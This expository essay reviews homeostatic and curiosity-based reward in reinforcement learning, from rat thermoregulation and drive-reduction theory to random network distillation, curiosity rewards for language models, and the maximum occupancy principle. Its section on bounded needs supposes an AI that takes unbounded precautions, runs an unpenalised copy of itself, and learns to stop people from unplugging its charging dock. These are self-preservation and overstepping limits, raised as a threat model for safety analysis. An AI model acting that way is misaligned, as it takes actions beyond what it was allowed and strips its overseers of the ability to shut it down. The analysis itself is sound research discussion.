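Because the agent maximises a sum of future rewards, it can act before a deficit arises, a behaviour that Hull's theory had trouble explaining. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. On the first day, the alcohol lowered the rats' body temperature well below normal. Over eight days this drop disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to start warming themselves when the cue appeared.

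Simulated agents rewarded for reducing drive also learned to warm up early, because this kept their temperature closer to normal over the whole day. By the same reasoning, a household robot could learn to charge a half-full battery before a long job upstairs.

An agent that learns only from experience might have to come close to death to learn that starvation is bad. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. It began by moving at random. Each move further from the set point was punished, which made the agent less likely to repeat that move when it returned to the same level. Over a million trials, its deviation never exceeded 40. Among 100,000 such agents over 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. This is reassuring for variables that change slowly, but the result depends largely on the steps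 being small, and an animal that falls through ice cannot retreat one unit at a time.

### Whether need explains reward

In their first paper, Keramati and Gutkin describe maximising reward as a means to the more basic aim of keeping the body stable. They do not read the theorem as reducing appetites to reward maximisation, although it can be read that way because a single reward function over internal states reproduces appetites. In the 2014 article, they complain that theories of learning often explain what animals seek by reward, and then define reward as whatever animals seek. By contrast, scientists can observe physiological stability.

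The equivalence holds in both directions, so the mathematics can't show which of these readings is right. In another of the eLife reports, a reviewer objected that Keramati and Gutkin had assumed the result in defining drive, rather than proving that animals work this way. That is a fair description of the theorem, but the definition still has testable consequences. An animal slightly below its set point should find a moderate meal more rewarding than a very large one. In older models, which multiply the size of the meal by the animal's hunger, reward keeps rising with size.

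The theory is a hypothesis about where an animal's reward comes from. Engineers can also use it to design one kind of reward function for a robot, but they still have to choose the variables, the set points and the exponents.

Experiments on taste complicate the hypothesis. In one, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then made the green key useless and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and they switched to it until they had drunk enough. For others, it sent the same amount straight into the stomach, and they never switched to it, although the water would have met their need. Yet how soon animals stopped seeking water depended on the total they had received, by either route.

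Keramati and Gutkin explain this by proposing that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based mainly on taste, of how food or water will change the internal state. The actual change depends on what the body absorbs. This also explains why animals work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. The theorem then holds only if the estimates are right on average. They can be wrong, much as de Font-Reaulx's reward signals can mislead an agent about basic value. Taste may not be the only source of these estimates. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite a later study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better.

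Editors at eLife raised obesity and drug-taking as apparent counterexamples. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, to the reward for especially tasty food, regardless of the animal's needs. When D is the squared deviation, a bonus of T on a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). A bonus of 12 on the 3-unit meal moves the set point from 10 to 12, and at level 9 the meal is worth 9 instead of −3. Simulated agents given such food settled above their original set point. The bonus describes overeating well, but adding it means accepting that some reward doesn't come from meeting a need.

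Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory covers only rewards for which the body has a regulatory system, and they leave rewards from novelty and social contact as a challenge. Social contact may turn out to fit the theory. The hypothalamus regulates many bodily needs, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite a 2025 study that identified a circuit there that appears to keep social contact in balance too.

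### Set points for money and careers

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield extend the theory to human ambitions. They start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature scores an animal's actions. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensation, and the animal has to work out the taste's value. They suggest that people form set points for such things as financial stability, moral worth and physical health, and that value is progress towards these set points.

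They give the example of a student choosing a career. To maximise reward, she would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. They think it more realistic that she first decides to become a lawyer. She can then judge smaller choices, such as whether to study or see friends, by whether they bring her closer to that state.

This account treats goals as appetites, which fits some goals better than others. Financial stability behaves much like an appetite because bills keep creating new deficits. Becoming a lawyer fits less well because the deficit doesn't return once someone has become one.

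Wealth seems to be a counterexample, since rich people often want to be richer. Juechems and Summerfield reply that people sometimes behave as if they had a set point for money. They cite a study of taxi drivers who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. This only partly answers the objection, because someone with a daily target could still want unlimited wealth over a lifetime.

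They also cite an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo. On each trial, participants chose between offers of lions and elephants, and they were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended on both the current imbalance and the size of the offers. In brain scans, activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The scans are suggestive, but the choices are weak evidence for set points, because the experimenters paid people to keep the numbers balanced and someone who cared only about money would have done so too.

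The most serious difficulty is explaining where the set points come from. Evolution is a plausible source for the one for thirst. But if reward is progress towards a goal, it is circular to say that the student makes law her goal because she expects it to be rewarding. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this problem and say they don't know the answer. They suggest that some goals are means to meeting simpler needs, that people adopt others from friends or advertising, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. They also allow that people do some things simply because they like them, such as having another bite of dessert when full.

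### Balancing several needs

Meeting one need can make another worse. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of fever. An infection pushes one variable out of range, and the body raises its temperature out of range too, which helps to fight the infection. An agent that minimises its total deviation over time can accept a temporary rise in one error, whereas an agent that corrected each error as it appeared would bring the fever down. The agent also has to explore while its stores run down. It should drink when it finds water, but it won't find food by staying there.

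D combines competing needs before the agent learns anything. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared this with combining them later. Their agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area, and could see only the nearby squares. Each agent had four internal variables, which began at 0.5, had set points of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step. It had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn in.

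One type of agent had a single neural network, which received the fall in overall drive as its reward. The other had four smaller networks, with about the same number of parameters in total. Each network received a reward for reducing the deviation of one variable and learned to estimate the value of every action for that variable. The agent added up the four estimates for each action and usually took the action with the highest total.

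The single network did better the longer it spent making mostly random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps, the longest period Dulberg and colleagues tested. The four-network agent did at least as well as the best single networks with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing one need also helped the agent explore for the others. When it went to drink, for example, it also saw places where it might later find food.

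Halfway through some lives, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three variables and did not clearly recover, while the four-network agent kept them steady. The formula for D suggests that this happened partly because the fixed variable shrank the single network's reward for correcting the others. With the exponents that Dulberg and colleagues used, reducing another variable's deviation from 2 to 1 normally earns a reward of 3 if all other needs are met. With one variable stuck 15 units from its set point, the same improvement earns about 0.03. The four networks had separate rewards, which did not shrink.

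So the advantage may come partly from the reward formula and not just from having separate networks. The four-network agent also still uses a common scale, because it adds together the values of food and water when it chooses an action. It therefore trades one against the other, but at a later stage. Dulberg and colleagues note that a more sophisticated way of choosing between the networks might work better than simple addition.

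### Whether bounded needs are safer

Some arguments about the dangers of AI involve an agent that always has reason to want more. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) think AI systems should be able to pursue bounded objectives like those of animals. An animal that drinks without limit neglects its other needs and also damages the water balance that drinking was supposed to restore. For objectives with no natural limit, such as accumulating money, Pihlakas and Kuriakose recommend diminishing returns, so that an agent gains more by attending to a neglected objective than by pushing one to an extreme.

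The case for safety follows from the shape of D. An agent that has met all its needs can't gain by doing more, so it has a reason to stop. If D squares the deviations, one large deviation raises D more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, which discourages the agent from sacrificing one need to perfect the rest.

Critics reply that a bounded target can still justify unbounded effort. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and D is the squared deviation from 100. The AI will not make a 101st paperclip. But if there is a 1% chance that a thief will take ten, which would raise D to 100, the expected value of D is 1. A lock that cuts the chance to 0.1% lowers the expected value to 0.1, and a wall around the bin might lower it further. Each precaution lowers it by less than the last, but it can always be lowered further.

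A designer could penalize effort, so that the AI stops when the benefit of another precaution is smaller than the penalty. But the AI might need little effort to run a copy of itself without the penalty. The copy would take the further precautions, such as building walls, and the original would benefit with almost no effort.

Defenders answer that this agent has only one need, while a well-designed agent would have many. If the copy used up resources or harmed people, it would push the original's other variables out of range. They add that precautions should also have diminishing returns, and that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away rather than have them guarded forever.

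These answers depend on the list of needs. The designer has to include everything that the copy might damage, and the original has to count the copy's effects as its own. Defenders accept this insofar as they regard bounded objectives as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The effect of a set point also depends on which variable it governs. A limit on paperclips restrains the agent, but a need for battery charge recurs for as long as the agent exists. An agent that learns to act before a deficit arises could learn to stop people from unplugging its charging dock.

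### Giving language models a target to hold

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models respect limits they were given. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times on each task, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest task with a set point, the model controlled an imaginary agent with one internal variable and a target of 100. At each step, the model chose how many potatoes the agent ate. Each potato raised the variable by one, and the variable also changed randomly by between −5 and +3 per step. The model could see the full history of its choices and their results.

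The model received a reward of 1 for each potato. If the variable was more than 10 units from its target, the model also received a penalty of 10 for every unit of deviation. The penalty for overeating was therefore far larger than the reward. Both models mostly kept the variable near its target.

They often failed when there were two independent variables, although each variable worked as before. In one run, GPT-4o mini controlled both well for about 40 steps, then kept raising the second when it was already too high, and that variable finished 227 above its target. In another, it began increasing the amount it chose for the second variable by fives, from 15 to 20 to 25, with occasional interruptions, until it chose 325 on the 99th step. That choice brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of 109,840. The run ended with the variable 10,978 above its target of 100.

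The models also had trouble with diminishing returns. In this task they divided up to ten units per step between two totals, which started at 110 and 120. Each additional unit earned less as a total grew, and letting the totals drift apart was penalized. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, then gave all ten to the first total at every remaining step, finishing with 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't prevent such failures.

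Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the behaviour resembles that of runaway optimisers, and suggest that models may fall back on maximising a single quantity. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers instead of responding to the situation. The steps of five fit copying especially well, since stopping would have earned more reward.

The results don't show how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out examples by reading the runs and gave no aggregate scores. Both models also date from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced them, so the tests are poor evidence about current systems.

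Pihlakas and Kuriakose described the targets and rewards in text but did not train the models on them, so they also tested something different from homeostatic reinforcement learning. Dulberg and colleagues trained their agents on drive reduction, and the agents held four variables near their set points with only about a million parameters.

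## The view that curiosity is its own kind of reward

Keramati and Gutkin left novelty out of their theory of bodily needs. Oudeyer and Kaplan accept White's argument that exploring does not respond to a bodily deficit. They think curiosity needs its own kind of reward, which an agent calculates by comparing pieces of information.

Psychologists had described such motives for decades, but Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued in *What is intrinsic motivation?* that these descriptions were too imprecise to build into a machine and sometimes inconsistent. They proposed a typology of rewards that a programmer could calculate.

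### Rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence

Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expected with what it observed. Competence-based rewards compare a goal that the agent set itself with what it achieved. (A third class compares signals that arrive at the same moment, such as a sound and a movement that go together, and ignores what the agent has learned.) These are the main types:

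| Type | Reward, apart from a constant | What the system has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty by visit count | 1/n or 1/√n | A count, n, for each state |
| Prediction error | error now | A model that predicts observations |
| Learning progress | earlier error − error now | The model and a record of its errors |
| Information gain | H(before) − H(after) | A probability for each possibility |
| Competence progress | earlier shortfall − shortfall now | A record of how close it came to each goal |

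The fourth visit to a state earns a reward of 0.25 under the first formula and 0.5 under the second. Counting visits works on a grid with a limited number of squares. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Designers can instead estimate a "pseudo-count" from how familiar similar images have become.

Prediction error is the distance between the predicted observation and the actual one. At each step the agent predicts what will follow its action, acts, observes the result and calculates the reward from the prediction error. It then uses the observation to improve its model and the reward to improve its policy. The policy therefore keeps steering the agent towards situations that become less rewarding as the model learns to predict them.

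Learning progress uses the same predictions but rewards a fall in their error. Information gain applies when the agent holds probabilities. Its formula uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Suppose the household robot assigns equal probability to a cup being in each of four drawers, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. If it opens one drawer and the drawer is empty, three possibilities remain. Its uncertainty falls to about 1.58 bits, and its reward is about 0.42. If the cup is in that drawer, its reward is 2.

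Rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty can penalize it for learning. If a robot is 90% sure that a cup is in the kitchen and not the study, and then finds evidence that makes the two equally likely, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a 1995 system that used relative entropy instead, which measures how far the probabilities have moved and is never negative. The robot would receive about 0.74 bits of reward for the same discovery.

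Competence progress rewards the robot for getting closer to a goal than it did before. Suppose it tries to turn the handle of the coffee grinder through a full circle. It stops 180 degrees short on the first attempt and 90 degrees short on the second, so it receives a reward proportional to the 90-degree improvement. Competence can lag behind knowledge, since a robot might predict perfectly that its gripper will slip off the handle and still be unable to turn it. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe a reward for the shortfall, which would lead the robot to pursue the goals it is worst at.

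Some rewards in the typology would not make an agent curious. One is inversely proportional to prediction error, so it draws the agent towards whatever it already predicts well. Oudeyer and Kaplan still class this reward as intrinsic, because it depends only on comparing information.

### A wall, a screen and a puzzle

Suppose that the robot can look at a blank wall, a screen of random noise or a puzzle that it is able to learn. Its prediction errors on three visits to each are as follows:

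| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit | Learning progress on the third visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Screen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the reward is the prediction error, the screen gives the most reward from the start, and the gap between it and the puzzle grows from 0.1 to 0.5 as the robot learns. If the reward is learning progress, the robot gets 0.2 on its second visit to the puzzle and again on its third, but nothing from the wall or the screen. Once its error on the puzzle stops falling, it gets nothing from the puzzle either.

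Researchers call a robot's attraction to a screen of random noise the noisy-TV problem. Rewarding the robot for reaching rarely visited states can cause the problem too, because every frame of noise may count as a new state. Rewarding information gain avoids it in principle, because a robot that knows the noise is random learns nothing from another frame. However, information gain is often impractical to calculate when the possibilities form a continuous range.

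Another response is to follow Berlyne and make intermediate novelty the most rewarding. If the ideal error were 0.5, the robot would prefer the puzzle on its second and third visits. But it would then watch a less noisy screen forever if the error stayed at 0.5. The engineer would also have to choose the ideal level, and one level may not suit every activity.

Learning progress has its own difficulties. The system must compare errors from similar situations. If it subtracted its latest error from the one before, regardless of situation, the robot could earn 0.88 by turning from the screen to the wall, over four times what it earns by learning about the puzzle. Oudeyer and Kaplan make this point with a robot that watches a leaf in the wind and then stares at a white wall. A puzzle that takes a long time to learn is also a problem. If the error stayed at 0.8 for fifty visits before it began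 to fall, the reward would not distinguish the puzzle from noise until then.

### Interest that fades and appetites that return

Hunger returns because the body keeps using up food. The robot doesn't use up what it has learned about the puzzle, so its interest won't return unless it forgets or the puzzle changes.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) call their reward for learning progress a drive, one that maintains learning progress in the same sense that other drives maintain levels of food or heat. The comparison is loose, because they want progress kept as high as possible, whereas an appetite has a set point.

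A designer can also write a curiosity reward that comes back after it fades. Dyna-Q+, which Richard Sutton described in 1990, adds a bonus for visiting a state, and the bonus grows with the time since the last visit. The simulated birds of Singh and colleagues had a similar reward for actions they had not taken recently. Such a reward suits a world that changes while the agent is elsewhere. Like hunger, it grows, disappears when satisfied and grows again, but it depends on how out of date the agent's knowledge is. Whether interest fades for good therefore depends on the formula, and rewards for learning progress give the clearest contrast with appetite.

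### The first curious machines

Around 1990, Schmidhuber designed a system in which one neural network, the world model, predicted the environment, and a controller received a reward whenever the prediction was wrong. As the model improved, familiar situations yielded less reward and the controller turned to other situations, which Schmidhuber called boredom. In a partly random environment, however, the controller would concentrate on whatever no model could predict, a flaw Schmidhuber identified in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991).

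The new design added a network that estimated how reliable the model's prediction was in each situation. The system updated this estimate after every observation and gave the controller the change as a reward. Schmidhuber tested the design in a simulated two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions followed fixed rules and others were random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the system explored at random. The experiment compared the design only with random exploration, so it did not show how much better it was to reward improvement than to reward error.

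Oudeyer and colleagues built a system that measured a robot's learning progress only among similar situations. It stored the robot's experiences and sorted them into regions, each with its own predictor and list of past errors. When a region held too many experiences, the system split it in two so that the outcomes within each part were as similar as possible. The robot usually took the action predicted to bring the most progress at the next step.

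In the first experiment, a simulated two-wheeled robot could make sounds of different frequencies near a toy, and had to predict its distance from the toy. One band of frequencies made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. A second band made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds. A third band made the toy move at random.

For the first 250 steps, the robot made all kinds of sound equally often. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, and later on the ones that made it stand still. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move randomly. Over 100 simulations, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and it also learned faster than a robot that sought the largest prediction errors. The random robot was ahead at first because the curious one spent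 its early steps on the easy sounds.

In the second experiment, the researchers put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock. It could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, and its sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or was facing something that swung back and forth. In one run it first looked around, then bit in all directions, then swung its leg without looking at a toy. Later it aimed its bites at the toy it could bite, and finally it aimed its leg swings at the other toy.

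Each run with the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand of its recorded actions and ran that 200 times. In every run the robot went through a period of often biting the toy successfully, and in 78% it went through a period of often knocking the other toy. In 34% of runs it went through the full sequence of looking, then misdirected bites and blows, then successful ones. Nobody had programmed this sequence, but the engineers had supplied the biting action and the sensor that detected a bite. The toys also returned to rest after every action, so the robot had only a small set of relations to discover.

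### Playing games without a score

Researchers ran much larger experiments once neural networks could learn from images. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari video games, with no reward except prediction error. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, since an agent can score well in some games just by staying alive.

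Predicting every pixel of the next image worked badly, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. The researchers therefore used a network φ to turn each image into a shorter list of numbers, and predicted that instead:

reward = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current image, aₜ is the action, and f is the model's prediction. In one version, φ was a network with random, fixed connections. In another, φ learned features that helped a network work out which action had led from one image to the next. Such features favour things the agent can affect.

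Agents with the learned features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with the random features did so in 70%. In *Breakout*, where a player hits a ball at a wall of bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as more disappear. Losing brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to avoid losing. When curious agents controlled both sides of the tennis game *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

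Random play is a low standard, and in some games the curious agents scored below it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often earns points because designers make games in which players who progress see new things. An agent's score therefore depends both on how curious it is and on how closely finding new things in that game goes along with earning points.

The researchers also tested the effect of a noisy television. They placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms and rewarded it for reaching the last one. The agent never got there without curiosity, but with it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned the route if they trained for long enough.

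### A prediction that chance cannot spoil

An agent may predict badly because it has had too little experience, because the outcome is random, because its model lacks the necessary information or capacity, or because training has failed to find a good model. Only too little experience is a reason to explore. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent had to predict.

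Their method uses two networks. The first has random connections that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the same image. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs, which is large for unfamiliar images because the second network has had little training on them. The target output depends only on the current image, so uncertainty about what will happen next no longer adds to the reward.

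The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must often take hundreds of correct steps between one reward and the next. The researchers compared the same learning algorithm with three kinds of reward, and these were the average final scores:

| Game | Points only | Points and error in predicting the next observation | Points and random network distillation | Average human |
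|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |

The 400 shows the noisy-TV problem arising without a television. To stop agents from memorising a fixed series of moves, the researchers had the game occasionally repeat the previous action. An agent near a doorway could not know whether one more step would take it through. The agent rewarded for failing to predict the next observation ended up going back and forth between two rooms.

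Random network distillation helped greatly in some games but hardly at all in others. One long run of *Montezuma's Revenge* visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed it once. To complete the level regularly, an agent has to save two keys for the final doors instead of using them on easier doors that give an immediate reward, and the bonus was too small to encourage this. Once the agents had collected the points they could reliably get, they often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

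The method also leaves a version of the screen problem unsolved. A screen that never shows the same picture twice stops being rewarding only if the second network learns to handle static in general.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. In a common form of training, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and answers like the correct ones become more likely. The model can settle on a few ways of answering and stop trying others.

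*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a curiosity reward for reasoning steps to which the model gives a low probability. A penalty stops a few extremely improbable words from dominating the reward. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, gives a bonus for answers with high perplexity, meaning that the model gave their words low probability. It caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward and weights it more heavily early in training. According to *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), CDE has a second curiosity signal, the disagreement among several networks that estimate how good an answer is.

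The caps and penalties are there because a language model can produce its own noise. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text. Burda and colleagues had already noted in the large-scale study of 2018 that an agent that produces its own randomness can reward itself without making progress. A perplexity bonus resembles the reward that favours the screen over the puzzle, because it encourages improbable answers whether or not the model learns from them. Disagreement among value estimates is a better sign of ignorance, since it should shrink as the networks see more similar answers.

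Intuitor, a method from 2025, does the opposite and rewards a model using only its own confidence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) classifies both Intuitor and CDE under intrinsic motivation. Both can belong there under Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology. A reward for confidence is a preference for the familiar, so it is intrinsic but is not curiosity.

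Better test scores after such training are weak evidence that curiosity caused the improvement. The same survey cites a 2025 finding that some models improve at mathematics even when the training rewards are spurious, apparently because the training brings out reasoning patterns the models had already learned.

### Whether these rewards amount to curiosity

Nadia Ady and colleagues, in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, argue that most of these methods miss what people ordinarily mean by curiosity. They focus on specific curiosity, the wish to find out a particular thing. One of their examples is a G. K. Chesterton story that mentions an odd splash of dark fluid on a white-papered wall. A reader who wonders how it got there turns the page and learns that two clergymen threw soup, so the reader finds the answer in a different place from where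 the question arose.

They list five properties of this kind of curiosity:

- Directedness: the curious person heads for the place where the answer might be.
- Cessation when satisfied: the curiosity ends once the person has the answer.
- Voluntary exposure: people seek out things that will make them curious, such as mystery novels.
- Transience: the curiosity also ends if something else takes the person's attention.
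- Coherent long-term learning: people tend to become curious about things that connect with what they already know.

The evidence for these varies. As an example of directedness, Ady and colleagues cite an experiment in which more people used a stairwell after researchers put a trivia question by the lift and said the answer was on the stairs. They acknowledge that few studies have tested cessation directly. In one that did, people who saw a blurred picture and then the clear version reported less curiosity than people who saw only the blurred one.

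An agent rewarded for surprise would get its reward when it read about the splash. It would learn to go back to that page, although the answer is on the next one. Ady and colleagues call such methods reactive because an agent can be rewarded for a new observation only after making it, when it is no longer new. They also describe "detachment", in which an agent uses up the bonus near the edge of unexplored territory, leaves, and has no reason to return and cross that edge.

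The charge of reactivity is weaker when an agent can generalise. Schmidhuber describes a world in which every red box contains a new, easily learned pattern and every blue box contains noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress only has to learn to open the next unopened red box, so its past rewards lead it to something it has never seen. But the agent learns which kind of box tends to be worth opening, whereas Chesterton's reader wants one particular answer and could recognise it.

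Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of their five properties of specific curiosity, in a grid world with one place that aroused its curiosity and others that could satisfy it. The agent went directly to its targets and learned to return to the place that made it curious. *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (2022) plots the lasting value the agent gave to that place separately from the value it gave to the places with answers. The researchers hand-coded the hardest part, recognising that there is something to find out. The agent therefore shows how specific curiosity could affect behaviour, but not how a machine could come up with its own questions.

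### Wanting knowledge without thinking about ignorance

Ady and colleagues say that a curious learner knows there is something it does not know. If this means thinking about one's own mind, many animals may be incapable of curiosity, and so may any machine without a concept of knowledge. The philosopher Ilhan Inan, whom they cite, argues that animals and children too young to speak are capable only of novelty-seeking and similar behaviour, but Ady and colleagues consider this conclusion hasty.

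Philosophers have traditionally defined curiosity as a desire for knowledge. Jennifer Nagel's essay *Natural Curiosity* draws on reinforcement learning to defend this definition for animals as well as people. A rat can want food without a theory of nutrition, and it might likewise seek knowledge without a concept of knowledge. On this account, what matters about a curious agent is what its motive aims at, and the screen of noise is a useful test of that. An agent that stays in front of the screen gets surprise without knowledge, so either it wants only surprise, or it wants knowledge but detects it poorly. An agent that leaves for the puzzle more plausibly wants knowledge.

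In *Basic Questions*, Peter Carruthers objects to explaining curiosity as a desire about one's own state of knowledge. Young children and many animals investigate things, but there is much less evidence that they think about what they know. Carruthers proposes that curiosity is a basic attitude whose content is a question. An animal that hears a rustle in the grass has an attitude with the content "what is that?", which makes it look and listen until it finds out, without needing to think "I do not know what that is."

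This makes curiosity easier for a machine to have, since the machine would not need to represent its own ignorance. But it would still need a state that specifies what it is trying to find out and guides its search. A visit count or a prediction error is only a number, so it does not specify a question.

The agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* comes closer in one respect, because its uncertainty leads it to search for something specific, as a question would. When it is uncertain how to use an unfamiliar phone app, it looks up information about that app and stores it on a card for later use. But it does this to complete a task, so its motivation is extrinsic.

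## The view that one intrinsic motive produces all drives and goals

Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) propose in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* that one intrinsic motive produces all of an animal's drives and goals. By contrast, designers who give an artificial agent a curiosity reward usually give it other rewards too, and have to decide how much each one counts.

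On this view, motives form a hierarchy with three levels. The top level is a single objective, which never changes and which the animal never completes. The middle level consists of drives, which are temporary needs such as thirst. ("Drive" here means the need itself, not just its strength at a given moment.) The bottom level consists of goals, which are plans with an end state that would satisfy a drive. Suppose an animal's objective is to keep moving through as much of the world as it can. It becomes thirsty, since without water it would soon stop moving, and it forms the goal of reaching one of two nearby wells. Once it has drunk, the goal and the thirst are gone, but the objective remains and later produces new drives and goals.

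On this view, food and water are therefore means to activity. In the simulations of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, a preference for variety was useful because it led the birds to worms.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues call a reward intrinsic only if it depends on the agent's policy. The reward from sugar does not, so they call it extrinsic, although the signal sugar produces is internal. They also classify electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, as extrinsic.

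### The regress of goals

The hierarchy is meant to stop a regress. Suppose an animal walks to the nearer well because it is thirsty. It is also hungry, so something must have put thirst ahead of hunger. If that was a higher goal, something must have selected it too, and so on without end. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little person in the head whose own behaviour would need explaining. A permanent objective solves the problem because nothing has to select it.

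But the permanent objective need not be intrinsic. A single extrinsic reward function with fixed weights for food and water would also stop the regress. The animal may not need a top objective. In Luck and d'Inverno's model, the strongest motivation can take control, and comparing strengths is not a further goal.

One argument for an intrinsic objective is that extrinsic rewards are arbitrary. The designer of a dishwashing robot could reward it for each clean dish, add a bonus for delicate glasses, and subtract points for noise and energy use. Nothing determines the right weights, and they may be wrong once the robot moves to a student canteen that has no delicate glasses.

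Another argument is that maximising extrinsic reward makes behaviour repetitive. In the standard setting, at least one optimal policy takes the same action every time it reaches a given state. Animals keep varying what they do, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite rodents that explored a maze when they could have stayed in a cage with free food. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a fixed policy can still produce varied behaviour if the state includes a record of the agent's recent actions.

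### A reward for variety

The objective they favour is the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, had set out earlier. An agent should act so that its future actions and states are as varied as possible. The value of a state is the average, over the paths the agent might take from it, of

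Σ γᵗ × [H(action at step t) + α × H(next state, given the state and action at step t)]

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for the robot's four drawers. An agent that chooses among n actions with equal probability has an action entropy of log₂ n bits. The second term measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted, and α sets its weight. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set α to 0 in most of their simulations, so only action entropy counted.

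They prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets certain conditions. A rare step must add more than a common one, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. For example, a step with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/4 makes a path with probability 1/8, which is worth 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The proof does not show that animals maximise occupancy.

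Because this reward depends on the policy, it can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, which no Markov reward can do.

It can also produce movement that looks purposeful. Suppose that α is 0 and an agent can stay in a room where it has two free actions at every step, or cross a corridor into a room where it has four. Crossing takes one step, during which it has no choice. If it makes this decision once and never goes back, the values in bits are

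staying = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

crossing = 0 + 2γ + 2γ² + … = 2γ/(1 − γ)

| Discount factor γ | Value of staying | Value of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |

At 0.5 the two are worth the same. At 0.9 the corridor is worth more, so the agent gains by giving up its freedom for one step. An observer would think it was heading for the larger room, although it gets no reward for arriving there.

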